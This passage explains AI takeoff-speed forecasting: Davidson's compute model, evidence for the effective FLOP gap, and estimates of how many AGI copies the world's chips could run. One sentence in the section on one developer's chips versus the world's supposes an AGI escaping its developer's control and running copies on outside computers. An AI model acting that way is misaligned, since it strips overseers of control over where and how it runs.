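The Full Takeoff Model also needs a compute requirement for every other share. It calculates these from the AGI requirement and the gap, using the rule that going from 1% to 20% takes half as many orders of magnitude of compute as going from 20% to 100%. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, the 1% requirement is therefore 10³⁰ FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute adds an average of about ten percentage points between 1% and 20%, and about 20 points above 20%.

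The *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that this rule was chosen for convenience. Davidson thinks the lower stretch is at least as long as the upper one, but assuming this would have contradicted the facts in some scenarios. Suppose AGI takes only 10³⁰ FLOP and the gap is four orders of magnitude. The 20% point is then at 10²⁶, and an equally long lower stretch would put 1% at 10²². Developers had passed 10²² long before 2022, so AI should already have been able to add far more than $500 billion a year to GDP, but its revenues didn't suggest that it could. The shape of the curve probably matters less than its length. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a later revision of the model's inputs, tried a smoother curve and found that it barely changed the date of full automation.

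### Evidence for a gap of four orders of magnitude

No one can measure the effective FLOP gap before AI has crossed it. Davidson collected eight kinds of indirect evidence and gave each a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Gap in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for AGI | At most about 12 | 5 |
| Limits of AI in 2022 | At most about 9 | 3 |
| Differences between domains | About 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
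| Progress within one domain | About 5 | 3 |
| Length of training tasks | More than 5 | 2 |
| Brain size across species | About 3 | 2 |
| Brain size among humans | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Difficulty of partial automation | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

Both upper limits assume that AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP to train. AI in 2022 couldn't readily perform 20% of tasks, so the gap must be smaller than the distance from that year's largest training run to AGI, which is 11.5 orders of magnitude. (Davidson's summary gives 7.5, which doesn't follow from his figures.) Davidson then guessed, partly from trying out the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, that even a run 300 times larger would fall short of 20%, which lowers the limit to nine orders of magnitude.

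The evidence on differences between domains is the most relevant, because the gap exists only if some tasks are much harder for AI than others. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the scores of GPT models on a set of language benchmarks and found that the easiest would pass 90% with four or five orders of magnitude less compute than the hardest. Davidson lowered this to three, because one benchmark closely resembled the models' training task and because newer methods gain more from each FLOP. He then added two, which was a guess, because paid work varies more than language tests do, and this gave a final figure of five. As a rougher comparison, AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 20,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-1, a language model of similar size.

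Progress within a single domain is weaker evidence about the gap. GPT-3 used about 2.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size would take AI from 20% of language tasks to all of them. In the board game Go, the world's best player is about 2,800 Elo points above an intermediate amateur. Each doubling of training compute gave DeepMind's Go program 300 to 700 points, so four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude, would cover that range. But an AI that matches the best Go player may still be unable to do other tasks, such as booking a flight.

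Horizon length, a concept from Bio Anchors, is how much an AI has to process during training before it's possible to tell whether a change made it better. A task that gives this feedback only after a month could take about five orders of magnitude more compute to learn than one that gives it after ten seconds. Davidson gives the concept little weight because he considers its usefulness debatable.

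Comparisons with brains lower the estimate. A chimpanzee's brain has about a third of the computing capacity of a human's, and humans may get another factor of three from better "software". If the step from chimpanzee to human is big enough to cross the gap in training compute, the gap is one or two orders of magnitude. A similar comparison with rats gives four to six. Both comparisons require guessing what fraction of office work a chimpanzee or a rat could do if evolution had selected it for that work.

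Among humans, a 10% larger brain is associated with about 4.5 extra IQ points. A tenfold increase equals about 24 successive increases of 10%, or about 110 points, which would take someone from an IQ of 45 to 155. If training compute grows with the square of an AI's size, that gap corresponds to 100 times the compute, or two orders of magnitude. This estimate extrapolates a correlation among ordinary people far beyond any existing brain. It also assumes that AI has the same profile of strengths as a person, whereas a pocket calculator, for example, multiplies better than anyone but can only do arithmetic.

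The last kind of evidence is qualitative. Suppose there are 100 basic tasks and every job uses 90 of them, but firms find AI worth installing only once it can do 80 of a job's 90. As AI learns the basic tasks one by one, it is not worth installing in any job for a long time, then becomes worth installing in nearly every job at about the same time. Because "readily" allows only a year of adjustment, such obstacles to adoption delay the 20% point and bring it closer to AGI.

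Davidson's estimate of four orders of magnitude is roughly a weighted average of all this, and it rises with the compute AGI requires. His best guess for the gap is two or three orders of magnitude if AGI takes only 10³⁰ FLOP, and five or six if it takes 10³⁸ or more.

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a published review of his work, rejects the averaging. It treats the brain comparisons as lower bounds because they ignore AI's uneven strengths, and it recommends using the highest lower bound instead of the mean. It would drop most of the evidence from within single domains. It also notes that separate sources of difficulty can add up. If language tasks span four orders of magnitude and tasks that need trial-and-error learning add another four, the full gap could be eight.

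The review is right about the lower bounds, and Davidson also says that these comparisons underestimate the gap. Without those comparisons, his remaining numerical evidence suggests about five. The difficulty of partial automation lowers the figure by an unknown amount, so four is still defensible. However, the evidence doesn't rule out three or six.

### Turning distance into time

The time to cross the gap is the gap divided by the speed at which effective compute grows:

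years = orders of magnitude to cross ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

Dividing the sum of the instantaneous growth rates of spending, hardware and software by ln 10, or about 2.3, gives the orders of magnitude gained per year.

Davidson assumes that investment accelerates after a "wake-up", when companies and governments recognise what AI could be worth. His estimates for the period that follows are:

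- Spending on the largest training run grows at 97%. Of this, 22% comes from the world making more chips and 75% from the run using a larger share of them.
- The FLOP that a dollar buys grow at about 25%.
- Software efficiency grows at 31%, which means a doubling every 2.2 years.

The growth rates sum to 153%, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude per year. This can't last, because a single run can hardly use more than about a tenth of the world's computing power. Once it reaches that limit, spending grows at only 22%. Faster hardware progress partly offsets this slowdown, and total growth settles at about 0.4 orders of magnitude per year. Growth averages roughly 0.5 over the whole period, so crossing four orders of magnitude takes 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years. Under the growth rates in Bio Anchors, 28% for each component, it would take 11 years.

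If the gap in training compute is only a factor of 100, and a developer can cover a factor of 10 by using a larger share of existing chips, takeoff lasts only two or three years. In an extreme case, one company buys most of a chipmaker's output for a year and makes its largest training run 100 times bigger.

The eight-year figure doesn't include any speedup from AI. When Davidson put his best guesses into the Full Takeoff Model, a more careful treatment of investment lengthened takeoff to about 12 years, and the effects of automation then shortened it to about five. If AI takes over half the tasks in chip research, for example, the researchers can put all their time into the other half, so output at least doubles. AI speeds up progress most near the end of the gap, when few tasks remain for people.

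Davidson estimates that automation makes takeoff about 2.5 times faster overall, but the effect varies between scenarios. In the slowest version of his middle scenario, automation cuts takeoff from 46.5 years to 27. In his best guess for a low AGI requirement, it cuts takeoff from 16.5 years to 3.7, a factor of 4.5. Multiplying five years by 2.5 is therefore unreliable for a forecaster who doubts that AI will speed up research much.

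### The spread of takeoff times

Davidson and Epoch AI also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which they ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. Each input was equally likely to fall between its conservative value and Davidson's best guess or between his best guess and its aggressive value. The median takeoff lasted about three years instead of five. One reason is that they redrew sets of inputs that made the AI of the time look too capable, which reduced the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. They also allowed for the possibility that AI research is much easier to automate than other work.

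| Percentile | Simulation | Simulation with AGI near 10³¹ FLOP | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 1.7 years | 3 years |
| 80th | 7.6 years | 3.9 years | 10 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 6.1 years | 20 years |

Each column gives the number of years between the 20% point and full automation of cognitive work. The simulated figures exclude runs in which full automation comes after 2100. The middle column uses a median AGI requirement of 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶.

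Davidson adjusted the main simulation's results by eye to reach his own estimate of takeoff length, which has nearly the same median but gives more probability to both short and long takeoffs. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff under a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump that the model can't represent. He also expected takeoff to last about 30% longer in general, because developers have to gather data and fit AI into their own research, and people whose tasks disappear need time to move to other tasks.

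To see which inputs matter most, he moved each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. His ranking for takeoff speed was:

1. The compute needed to train AGI.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. How much research speeds up when the number of researchers doubles.
4. How much software improves for a given research effort.
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than other work.
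6. How badly the remaining human tasks hold back research.
7. How far longer thinking can replace training.

The AGI requirement comes first because it has two effects. A low requirement limits the size of the gap. It also means that AI reaches 20% of tasks while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, which leaves room for a sudden scale-up.

If the training compute required for AGI is fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings AGI sooner, because AI that can do 20% of tasks arrives earlier and has longer to help with research. Someone who forecasts both a slow takeoff and late AGI therefore has to assume that AGI requires a very large amount of compute.

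Both top inputs describe the compute scale, where the evidence is weakest. The percentiles show how Davidson's guesses combine, so running more simulations wouldn't make them more accurate. The review also warns that the ranking could mislead, since an input that matters little when the others are at their defaults may matter a great deal when they take other values.

### Placing today's AI on the scale

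Even if the 10³² and 10³⁶ figures were exactly right, a forecaster would still need to know how much training compute current AI uses. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is a convenient example because Epoch AI estimated its training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Converting this to 2020 FLOP requires multiplying it by the factor by which software progress made training more efficient over the five years since 2020.

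Davidson assumed that software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, which he called conservative. Most measurements in specific domains gave a doubling every one or two years. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, gave a much higher rate in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024). He said that the compute a language model needs for a given performance was falling about threefold a year, while the physical compute in training runs was growing about fourfold. The table adds a rate twice as high as Epoch AI's, and its last column assumes that physical compute keeps growing fourfold a year.

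| Software progress | Grok 4 in 2020 FLOP | Orders of magnitude below 10³² | Year AI reaches 10³² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 2 × 10²⁷ | 4.7 | 2032 |
| 3 times a year | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 2.9 | 2028 |
| 6 times a year | 3.9 × 10³⁰ | 1.4 | 2026 |

Depending on the assumed rate of software progress, the same AI with the same physical training run can be almost five orders of magnitude short of the 20% point or less than one and a half. An error in that rate affects both the estimated starting point and the estimated speed of progress from there. Uncertainty about physical compute is minor by comparison. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, so Epoch AI infers it from benchmark scores and the chips a company probably had. Sevilla said that such an estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra could be off by a factor of five, or 0.7 orders of magnitude.

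The slowest rate now looks wrong, at least when combined with Davidson's requirements. It would put a typical frontier model of autumn 2026 at about 2 × 10²⁸, nearly two orders of magnitude below the point where his curve reaches 1% of tasks, but AI can probably do more than 1% already. Either software has improved faster than he assumed, or the requirements are lower than he estimated, or both.

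An example Sevilla gave Filan provides a rough independent check. GPT-2 cost an estimated $100,000 to train in 2019, and five years later the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained an equivalent model for about $700. If hardware improved by 35% a year, the rate Sevilla gave, it accounts for a factor of about 4.5 in this 143-fold reduction. The remaining factor of 32 is equivalent to software efficiency doubling every year.

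However, GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and software gains may be larger at larger scales. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* cites measurements in which the transformer, the design behind modern language models, gained a larger advantage over the older LSTM design as compute increased. By its calculation, a multiplier measured at 10²⁴ FLOP would understate the advantage at 10³⁶ FLOP by a factor of about 150, and three such advances would make the error a factor of several million. If software gains do grow with compute, effective compute isn't simply hardware multiplied by software, and no single yearly rate can place Grok 4 on the scale.

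The base year can also cause mistakes. Epoch AI's interactive version of the model states its requirements in 2022 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, one 2022 FLOP is equivalent to nine 2020 FLOP, so copying a number from one version to the other without converting it makes it wrong by a factor of nine.

Estimates of training compute also depend on how long the AI can think. An AI that generates many answers and picks the best one can perform like an AI with far more training. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which choosing among 100 solutions to maths problems helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thought this could reduce the training compute for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, perhaps more, and including it in his model brought his best-guess date for AGI forward by about five years. Developers have since built "reasoning" models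 around longer thinking, so an estimate of required training compute means little without a specified thinking time.

### Starting from today's AI instead

Starting from what AI can do now and extrapolating to full automation avoids some of these problems. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* starts from the AI of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It estimates their training compute at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, in 2022 units, and assumes that they could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's curve spans six orders of magnitude of compute between 1% and 100% automation, with about 5.3 of them above 2.5%. Full automation would then require 2 × 10³² FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude less than his original 10³⁶.

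The update also raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5 times a year to 12 times a year, by multiplying Epoch AI's estimates of fourfold annual growth in physical compute and threefold annual growth in efficiency. The two changes together moved the model's date for full automation from about 2040 to late 2028.

According to the update itself, its 2.5% estimate is hard to ground in data. The estimate is also a share of AI research tasks, but the update uses it to position a curve for the whole economy, even though Davidson expects research to be easier to automate. If AI could do 2.5% of AI research but only 1% of all work, the remaining gap in training compute would be six orders of magnitude instead of 5.3.

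Still, this approach has an advantage: it requires only the remaining distance and the speed, not an estimate of how many 2020 FLOP today's AI represents. On Davidson's curve, AI in late 2026 has six orders of magnitude to go if it can readily perform 1% of cognitive tasks, and about four if it can perform 17%. At 12 times a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude, those distances take about 5.6 and 3.8 years, before any speed-up from AI doing research. The large disagreement about today's task share therefore changes the date by less than two years, provided the gap really is four orders of magnitude.

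Growth in training compute may also slow. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, which contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. A run longer than about nine months makes little economic sense, because a developer who starts later with better chips and algorithms can overtake it. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. Without longer runs, annual growth in compute would fall from fourfold to a little under threefold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips. Crossing four orders of magnitude would then take about 4.3 years instead of 3.7.

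### Other scales for capability

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by computational complexity instead of choosing a compute requirement for each share. As computing advances, machines can handle more complex tasks, so the automated share is the fraction of tasks below the current limit. Davidson's curve is one example of how tasks could be distributed by complexity, but Korinek and Suh treat the shape of the distribution as an open question and compare several.

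Machines eventually automate all human work if its tasks have a maximum complexity, but not if the distribution of complexity has a long tail with no maximum. Suppose that AI can do 20% of tasks and each further order of magnitude of compute automates half of what is left. The share rises to 60%, 80%, 90% and 95% over four orders of magnitude, the size of Davidson's gap. Getting to 99% takes more than six, and the share never reaches 100%. A forecast of the time to "about 100%" therefore depends heavily on what share counts as "about 100%". Korinek and Suh assume these distributions to study wages and output, so they offer no measured curve that a forecaster could use in place of Davidson's.

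METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI can complete with 50% success. Because it measures what AI does, it requires no guesses about secret training runs or the efficiency of algorithms. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

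METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current set of tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. The time horizon can therefore show that newer models are above that level, but not how far above.

Converting a horizon into a task share would require knowing how paid work divides by task length, and length would have to determine difficulty in the same way in every field. METR's tasks are mostly software work. On GDPval, whose office tasks take seven hours on average, the best model in 2025 matched or beat professionals in nearly half of comparisons. METR's horizon for GPT-5, a leading model of the same period, was about three and a half hours. The two tests use different measures of success, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they give no reason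 to expect a horizon measured on code to apply to law or accounting. A 50% success rate may also be far too low for an employer who can't easily check the work.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The index can compare models with no benchmarks in common, and it can still distinguish between the newest models, which METR's horizon can't. But its points have no meaning outside the index, and it doesn't show which score corresponds to 20% of cognitive tasks.

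Epoch AI's recent figure is a gain of about 14 points a year. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, one order of magnitude corresponds to about 13 points, and a gap of four orders of magnitude would be about 52 points, more than the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. However, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Unless growth in effective compute sped up by as much, each order of magnitude now corresponds to more points than it used to.

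None of these scales has been shown to predict the share of tasks that AI can automate. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* describes a model that relies heavily on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between compute and performance. But a relationship between compute and test scores doesn't show how scores translate into paid work. The review of Davidson's work suggested starting his model in 2012 and checking how well it predicts the following decade. Checking the task share this way would require a series of past shares, and researchers can't yet agree on the share for a single year.

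## Estimating how many AGIs the available compute can run

The number of AGIs that can run at once comes from a division:

copies = compute available for running AI ÷ compute that one copy uses

The number of AGI copies that the available compute can run determines whether an AI that can perform a task could also automate it. The available compute and the compute each copy needs are both measured in FLOP/s, because running an AI uses computation continuously, whereas training takes a fixed total. Published estimates of the number of copies range from about 100,000 to ten trillion, mostly because forecasters count different chips and define a copy differently.

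Davidson tried the sum on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, by supposing that OpenAI switched the chips that had trained the model to running it:

1. Training took about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days, so the chips did 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.
2. GPT-4 uses about 7 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce one token, so the chips could produce about 4.3 million tokens a second.
3. If each copy produces 10 tokens a second, or seven to eight words, the chips can work on more than 400,000 tasks in parallel. Davidson's own figure is about 420,000, and the rounded inputs here give slightly more.

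At least one retelling of this calculation puts the training run at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP but keeps the 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A run of that size gives 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which cuts the number of copies by a third. Spreading the same training over twice as many days halves the number of copies, because the developer needs only half as many chips for training and runs the copies on those chips.

A shortcut shows what drives the result. Training a standard language model takes about 6 FLOP for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token of training text. Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The same chips can therefore generate three tokens in the time they need to train on one. If *D* is the number of training tokens, *T* the length of the run in seconds and *s* the tokens each copy produces per second, then

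copies = 3*D* ÷ (*T* × *s*)

and the number of parameters cancels out. With ten trillion training tokens, 10⁷ seconds and 10 tokens a second, the answer is 300,000, which Davidson has also given for GPT-4. A successor with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would take 100 times as much compute to train but only ten times as much per token to run. If its developer trained it in the same number of days, the training chips could run ten times as many copies.

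### From GPT-4 to ten trillion AGIs

In Davidson's best-guess case, the chips used to train AGI could then run about ten trillion copies of it, more than a thousand for every person alive. Training takes 10³⁶ FLOP over 10⁷ seconds, so the chips do 10²⁹ FLOP/s. Each copy needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times the standard estimate for the human brain. For a given runtime requirement, the more compute AGI takes to train, the more copies its developer can run as soon as training ends. If AGI took only 10³⁰ FLOP to train over the same period and still needed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run, the training chips could run just ten million copies.

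The estimate of ten trillion AGIs is hard to take literally because it is calculated in 2020 FLOP. This assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run AGI as much as the compute needed to train it. For example, a developer might reach the equivalent of 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms by using 10³⁰ physical FLOP and algorithms a million times more efficient. Under this assumption, each AGI would run on 10¹⁰ physical FLOP/s, less than an ordinary phone can do. If the compute needed to run AGI had fallen only a thousandfold, the same chips could run ten billion AGIs. That would still meet Davidson's milestone for AI's collective ability passing humanity's, but the thousandfold difference between the two estimates depends on an assumption that nobody has tested over such a range.

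### One developer's chips or the world's

Counting only the chips that trained the AGI may greatly underestimate how many copies could run. A company with the only AI that could do any remote job would earn more from a rented chip than any other customer could, so it could outbid them all and spend its profits on renting more chips. If two companies had such an AI, they would bid against each other, but the chips would run AGI whichever company won. If thieves copied the model's parameters, or the AGI escaped its developer's control, copies could also run on computers that the developer never rented. These possibilities suggest basing the estimate on most of the world's AI chips.

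Some forecasters use the narrower count because they expect such an expansion to take time. Cloud companies have already sold much of their capacity under long contracts, rival developers would keep their own chips, and customers would need a while to decide what to buy from an AGI. A government might also confine AGI to secure machines. These forecasters multiply one developer's count by two or three to allow for rivals who reach AGI at about the same time.

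The narrower count is right for the first months, and the wider count, based on the world's chips, is right for some time after. Which one to use depends on whether anything decisive could happen in those first months. If the developer could use its copies to make much better AI before anyone else had AGI, the initial number of copies matters a great deal. Otherwise the wider count is the better guide.

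The world has about 30 times as much AI compute as OpenAI uses to run models. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, and used about 44% of that, or 480,000, to run models. The world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025.

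Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a developer with 30% of the world's chips could run about as many copies next year as the whole world could this year. The developer could also stop training and use all its chips to run AGI. If it had been using 44% of its compute to run models, as OpenAI does, this would multiply the number of copies by 2.3, but it would have to stop work on a model that is better or takes less compute to run.

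### Memory as the limit

Davidson's GPT-4 calculation counts only arithmetic, but running an AI also takes memory. A language model stores intermediate results for each token in its context in a KV cache, so that it needn't process the whole context again for every new token. The chip reads this cache from fast memory beside it each time the model generates a token. AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, may have hundreds of thousands of tokens in context. The chips running them can run out of memory, or take too long to read it, while most of their arithmetic capacity is idle.

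The table gives a rough calculation based on Epoch AI's listed specifications for Nvidia's GB300 rack, which has 72 chips. It assumes that an agent uses 10¹¹ FLOP per token, produces 35 tokens a second and reads its full 10-gigabyte cache for each token. The speed is the minimum Epoch AI used in its analysis, while the other two values are illustrative.

| Limit | Rack's capacity | Use per agent | Agents per rack |
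|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.08 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s | about 310,000 |
| Memory size | 20.7 terabytes | 10 gigabytes | about 2,100 |
| Memory speed | 576 terabytes per second | 350 gigabytes per second | about 1,600 |

The lowest of the three limits sets the number of agents, so a forecaster who considered only arithmetic would overestimate that number almost 200-fold. With a cache of one gigabyte, the overestimate would still be almost 20-fold. Epoch AI counts 21,000 GB300 racks sold, plus 27,000 of the older GB200, which has the same memory speed but only 13.4 terabytes of memory. On the same assumptions, these racks together could run about 70 million agents. The real number would be lower, because the racks never reach their theoretical speed and must also hold the model.

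Agents use memory even when they do little new computation. More than 85% of the tokens that agents process on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, come from stored prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. These tokens take little compute to process again but still occupy memory. A token count therefore overstates how much arithmetic agents need and is a poor measure of how much memory they use.

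The number of agents running on AI chips can grow faster than the chips' computing power, because it also depends on memory. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while their peak 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure is for an agent that stores 262,000 tokens of context and processes about 1,000 new tokens per request, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). On this workload, one GB300 does the work of eight H200s, an earlier generation of chip. A test with the model Kimi K3 reached only about half the calculated output. Epoch AI expects the growth to slow, because it models a gain of only about 2.2-fold from the GB300 to Nvidia's next platform.

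Artificial Analysis now measures agents per chip directly, with a benchmark that replays recorded coding work and counts how many agents a system can serve before they become too slow. On this test, NVIDIA reports up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt for the GB300 as for the H200. This is the manufacturer's best case, and the average context in the test is about 27,000 tokens, a tenth of the context in Li's index. Such results could replace the guess about FLOP per token in the copies formula if the recorded work resembles the work the forecaster has in mind.

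### Why the first AGIs could be few and expensive

The GPT-4 calculation assumes that a copy generating 10 tokens a second can do one person's work. An AI might need far more tokens to match a professional, either to reason at great length or to make many attempts and choose the best. If it needed 1,000 times as many, 420,000 parallel copies would be equivalent to 420 workers.

Developers can train AGI with less compute if they use more compute to run it. For example, a developer that can't afford the training run AGI would normally require could train a model with a tenth of the parameters on a tenth of the data, which takes a hundredth of the training compute. To compensate, it would have the model generate 1,000 times as many tokens per task. Each token would take a tenth as much compute, so each task would take 100 times as much. The developer would get AGI sooner, but a given stock of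 chips could run only a hundredth as many copies.

Something like this is quite likely for the first system that qualifies as AGI. Developers competing to build it will use every method that improves performance, including costly ones, so it will probably be expensive to run. Epoch AI put the cost of having GPT-5 do an hour of a software engineer's work at $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer. If the AI cost 100 times as much, the same work would cost $100 to $1,000, and few firms would pay that much.

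The trade has limits. Epoch AI points out that people can do many tasks that current AI can't do with any amount of running compute. A developer who relies on long reasoning may therefore get a system that is excellent at mathematics, where it can check its own attempts, but still can't run an office.

People disagree about how long the first AGIs would stay scarce. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reasoning costs will be a lasting burden, because developers pay them with every use but pay for training only once. Epoch AI replied that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly, so high initial costs may not last. Some people expect the first AGIs to cut their own running costs within days. That seems doubtful if there are only 420 of them. By Epoch AI's rough count, the leading AI companies already have about 10,000 employees, and a few hundred more researchers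 would not transform their output unless they were much better or faster than the existing ones.

### Estimates for OpenAI, for 2027 and for the world's chips

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) uses token counts instead of comparing chips with brains. It divides the estimated number of tokens GPT-5 generated each day by the number that would match one person's working day.

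OpenAI's daily token output was estimated in two ways. The first starts from its hardware. Its 480,000 H100 equivalents could do about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, allowing for chips achieving only 5–30% of their peak in practice. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that is 17 to 100 trillion tokens. The second starts from ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for customers who connect their own software, that is 20 trillion tokens. The median of the combined estimates was 19 trillion.

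They also had two ways to estimate what a person's day is worth in tokens:

- People think at about 380 words a minute, which is roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion by this gives 80 million workers.
- On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. This gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

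Their combined median is 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The article's subtitle gives "tens of millions", which is above the median but well inside the interval. Epoch AI also compares the result with the older method of dividing compute by the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That method gives about 100,000 workers, which Epoch AI calls 500 times smaller, but 7 million is only about 70 times as many. A median near 50 million would fit both the subtitle and the factor of 500, but the article's inputs support 7 million.

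The evidence from METR's tasks deserves more weight than the comparison with thinking speed, because it is based on how many tokens an AI uses to finish a task. But those tasks are in software, and the ratio differs for other kinds of work. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would think while translating it.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario from the AI Futures Project, projects about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. They would use only 6% of the leading company's compute, mostly on chips specialised for running models, but this depends on large gains in algorithms. Each copy would think at 500 words a second, which implies that people think at 10 words a second. Denain and colleagues use a human rate of 380 words a minute, which would make the same AI almost 80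 times as fast as a person. The two groups would therefore count different numbers of workers on identical chips.

A newer estimate, Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), covers far more hardware. It starts from the supply of memory, which limits the production of AI chips. Li and Bye took projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027, worked out how many GB300-class chips that memory could equip, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. An agent here is one continuously running session of a leading model. Epoch AI summarises the result as 33 to 171 million agents. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the central estimate rises to 1.9 billion on the same chips, 11 to 58 times as many.

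| Estimate | Compute counted | Meaning of a copy | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4 | Chips that trained it | One task at 10 tokens a second | About 420,000 |
| Davidson, best guess for AGI | Chips for a 10³⁶ FLOP training run | AGI using 10¹⁶ FLOP/s (2020 algorithms) | About 10 trillion |
| Denain and colleagues | OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | A person's working day, on tasks GPT-5 can do | 7 million |
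| AI 2027 | 6% of one company's compute, late 2027 | Superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed | About 1 million |
| Li and Bye, leading models | Chips built with memory shipped 2025–2027 | A continuous session | 33–171 million |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | The same chips | A continuous session | About 1.9 billion |

Not all the agents in Li and Bye's estimate will be at work by the end of 2027. Delays in building data centres could leave chips idle, and developers will use many chips for training and experiments. In their revenue estimate, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers. That share could run 7 to 34 million agents on the leading models.

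### From copies to human-equivalent workers

Agents can work around the clock, so Li and Bye compare them with human workers by hours worked. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes 40, so one agent works as many hours as 4.2 employees. The 33 to 171 million agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, and 1.9 billion agents that each need less compute would work as many as about 8 billion. By comparison, the United States has around 100 million knowledge workers.

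Hours are only part of the conversion. A fuller version is

workers = copies × (hours run ÷ hours a person works) × relative speed × (success rate − checking cost)

where the checking cost is the time a person spends on each attempt, as a fraction of the time it would take to do the task by hand. The formula treats failed attempts as worthless and assumes that the checker catches them all.

At the low figure of 33 million, agents that have work to do only half the time supply as many hours as 69 million people. If they work three times as fast as people, they attempt as much as 208 million people would. If 60% of attempts succeed and checking takes 20% of the labour people would need to do the work themselves, the net saving is 40% of that labour, or 83 million workers. At a 25% success rate the saving falls to 10 million workers, and at 20% the agents save no labour, however many there are.

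Checking the agents' work could also limit how many of them people can use. In this example, it would occupy 42 million people full time. With more reliable AI, more attempts would succeed and people could check fewer of them.

The speed multiplier is hard to choose because it varies with the task. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an estimate on a personal website, treats agents as 10 to 100 times as fast as people at code and documents but no faster at operating ordinary desktop software. It cites research in which agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people for the same task. Suppose a person spends half of a job writing and half clicking through menus. An agent that writes ten times as fast but clicks no faster would finish the job in 55% of the time. That makes it 1.8 times as fast overall, well below the average of the two speeds.

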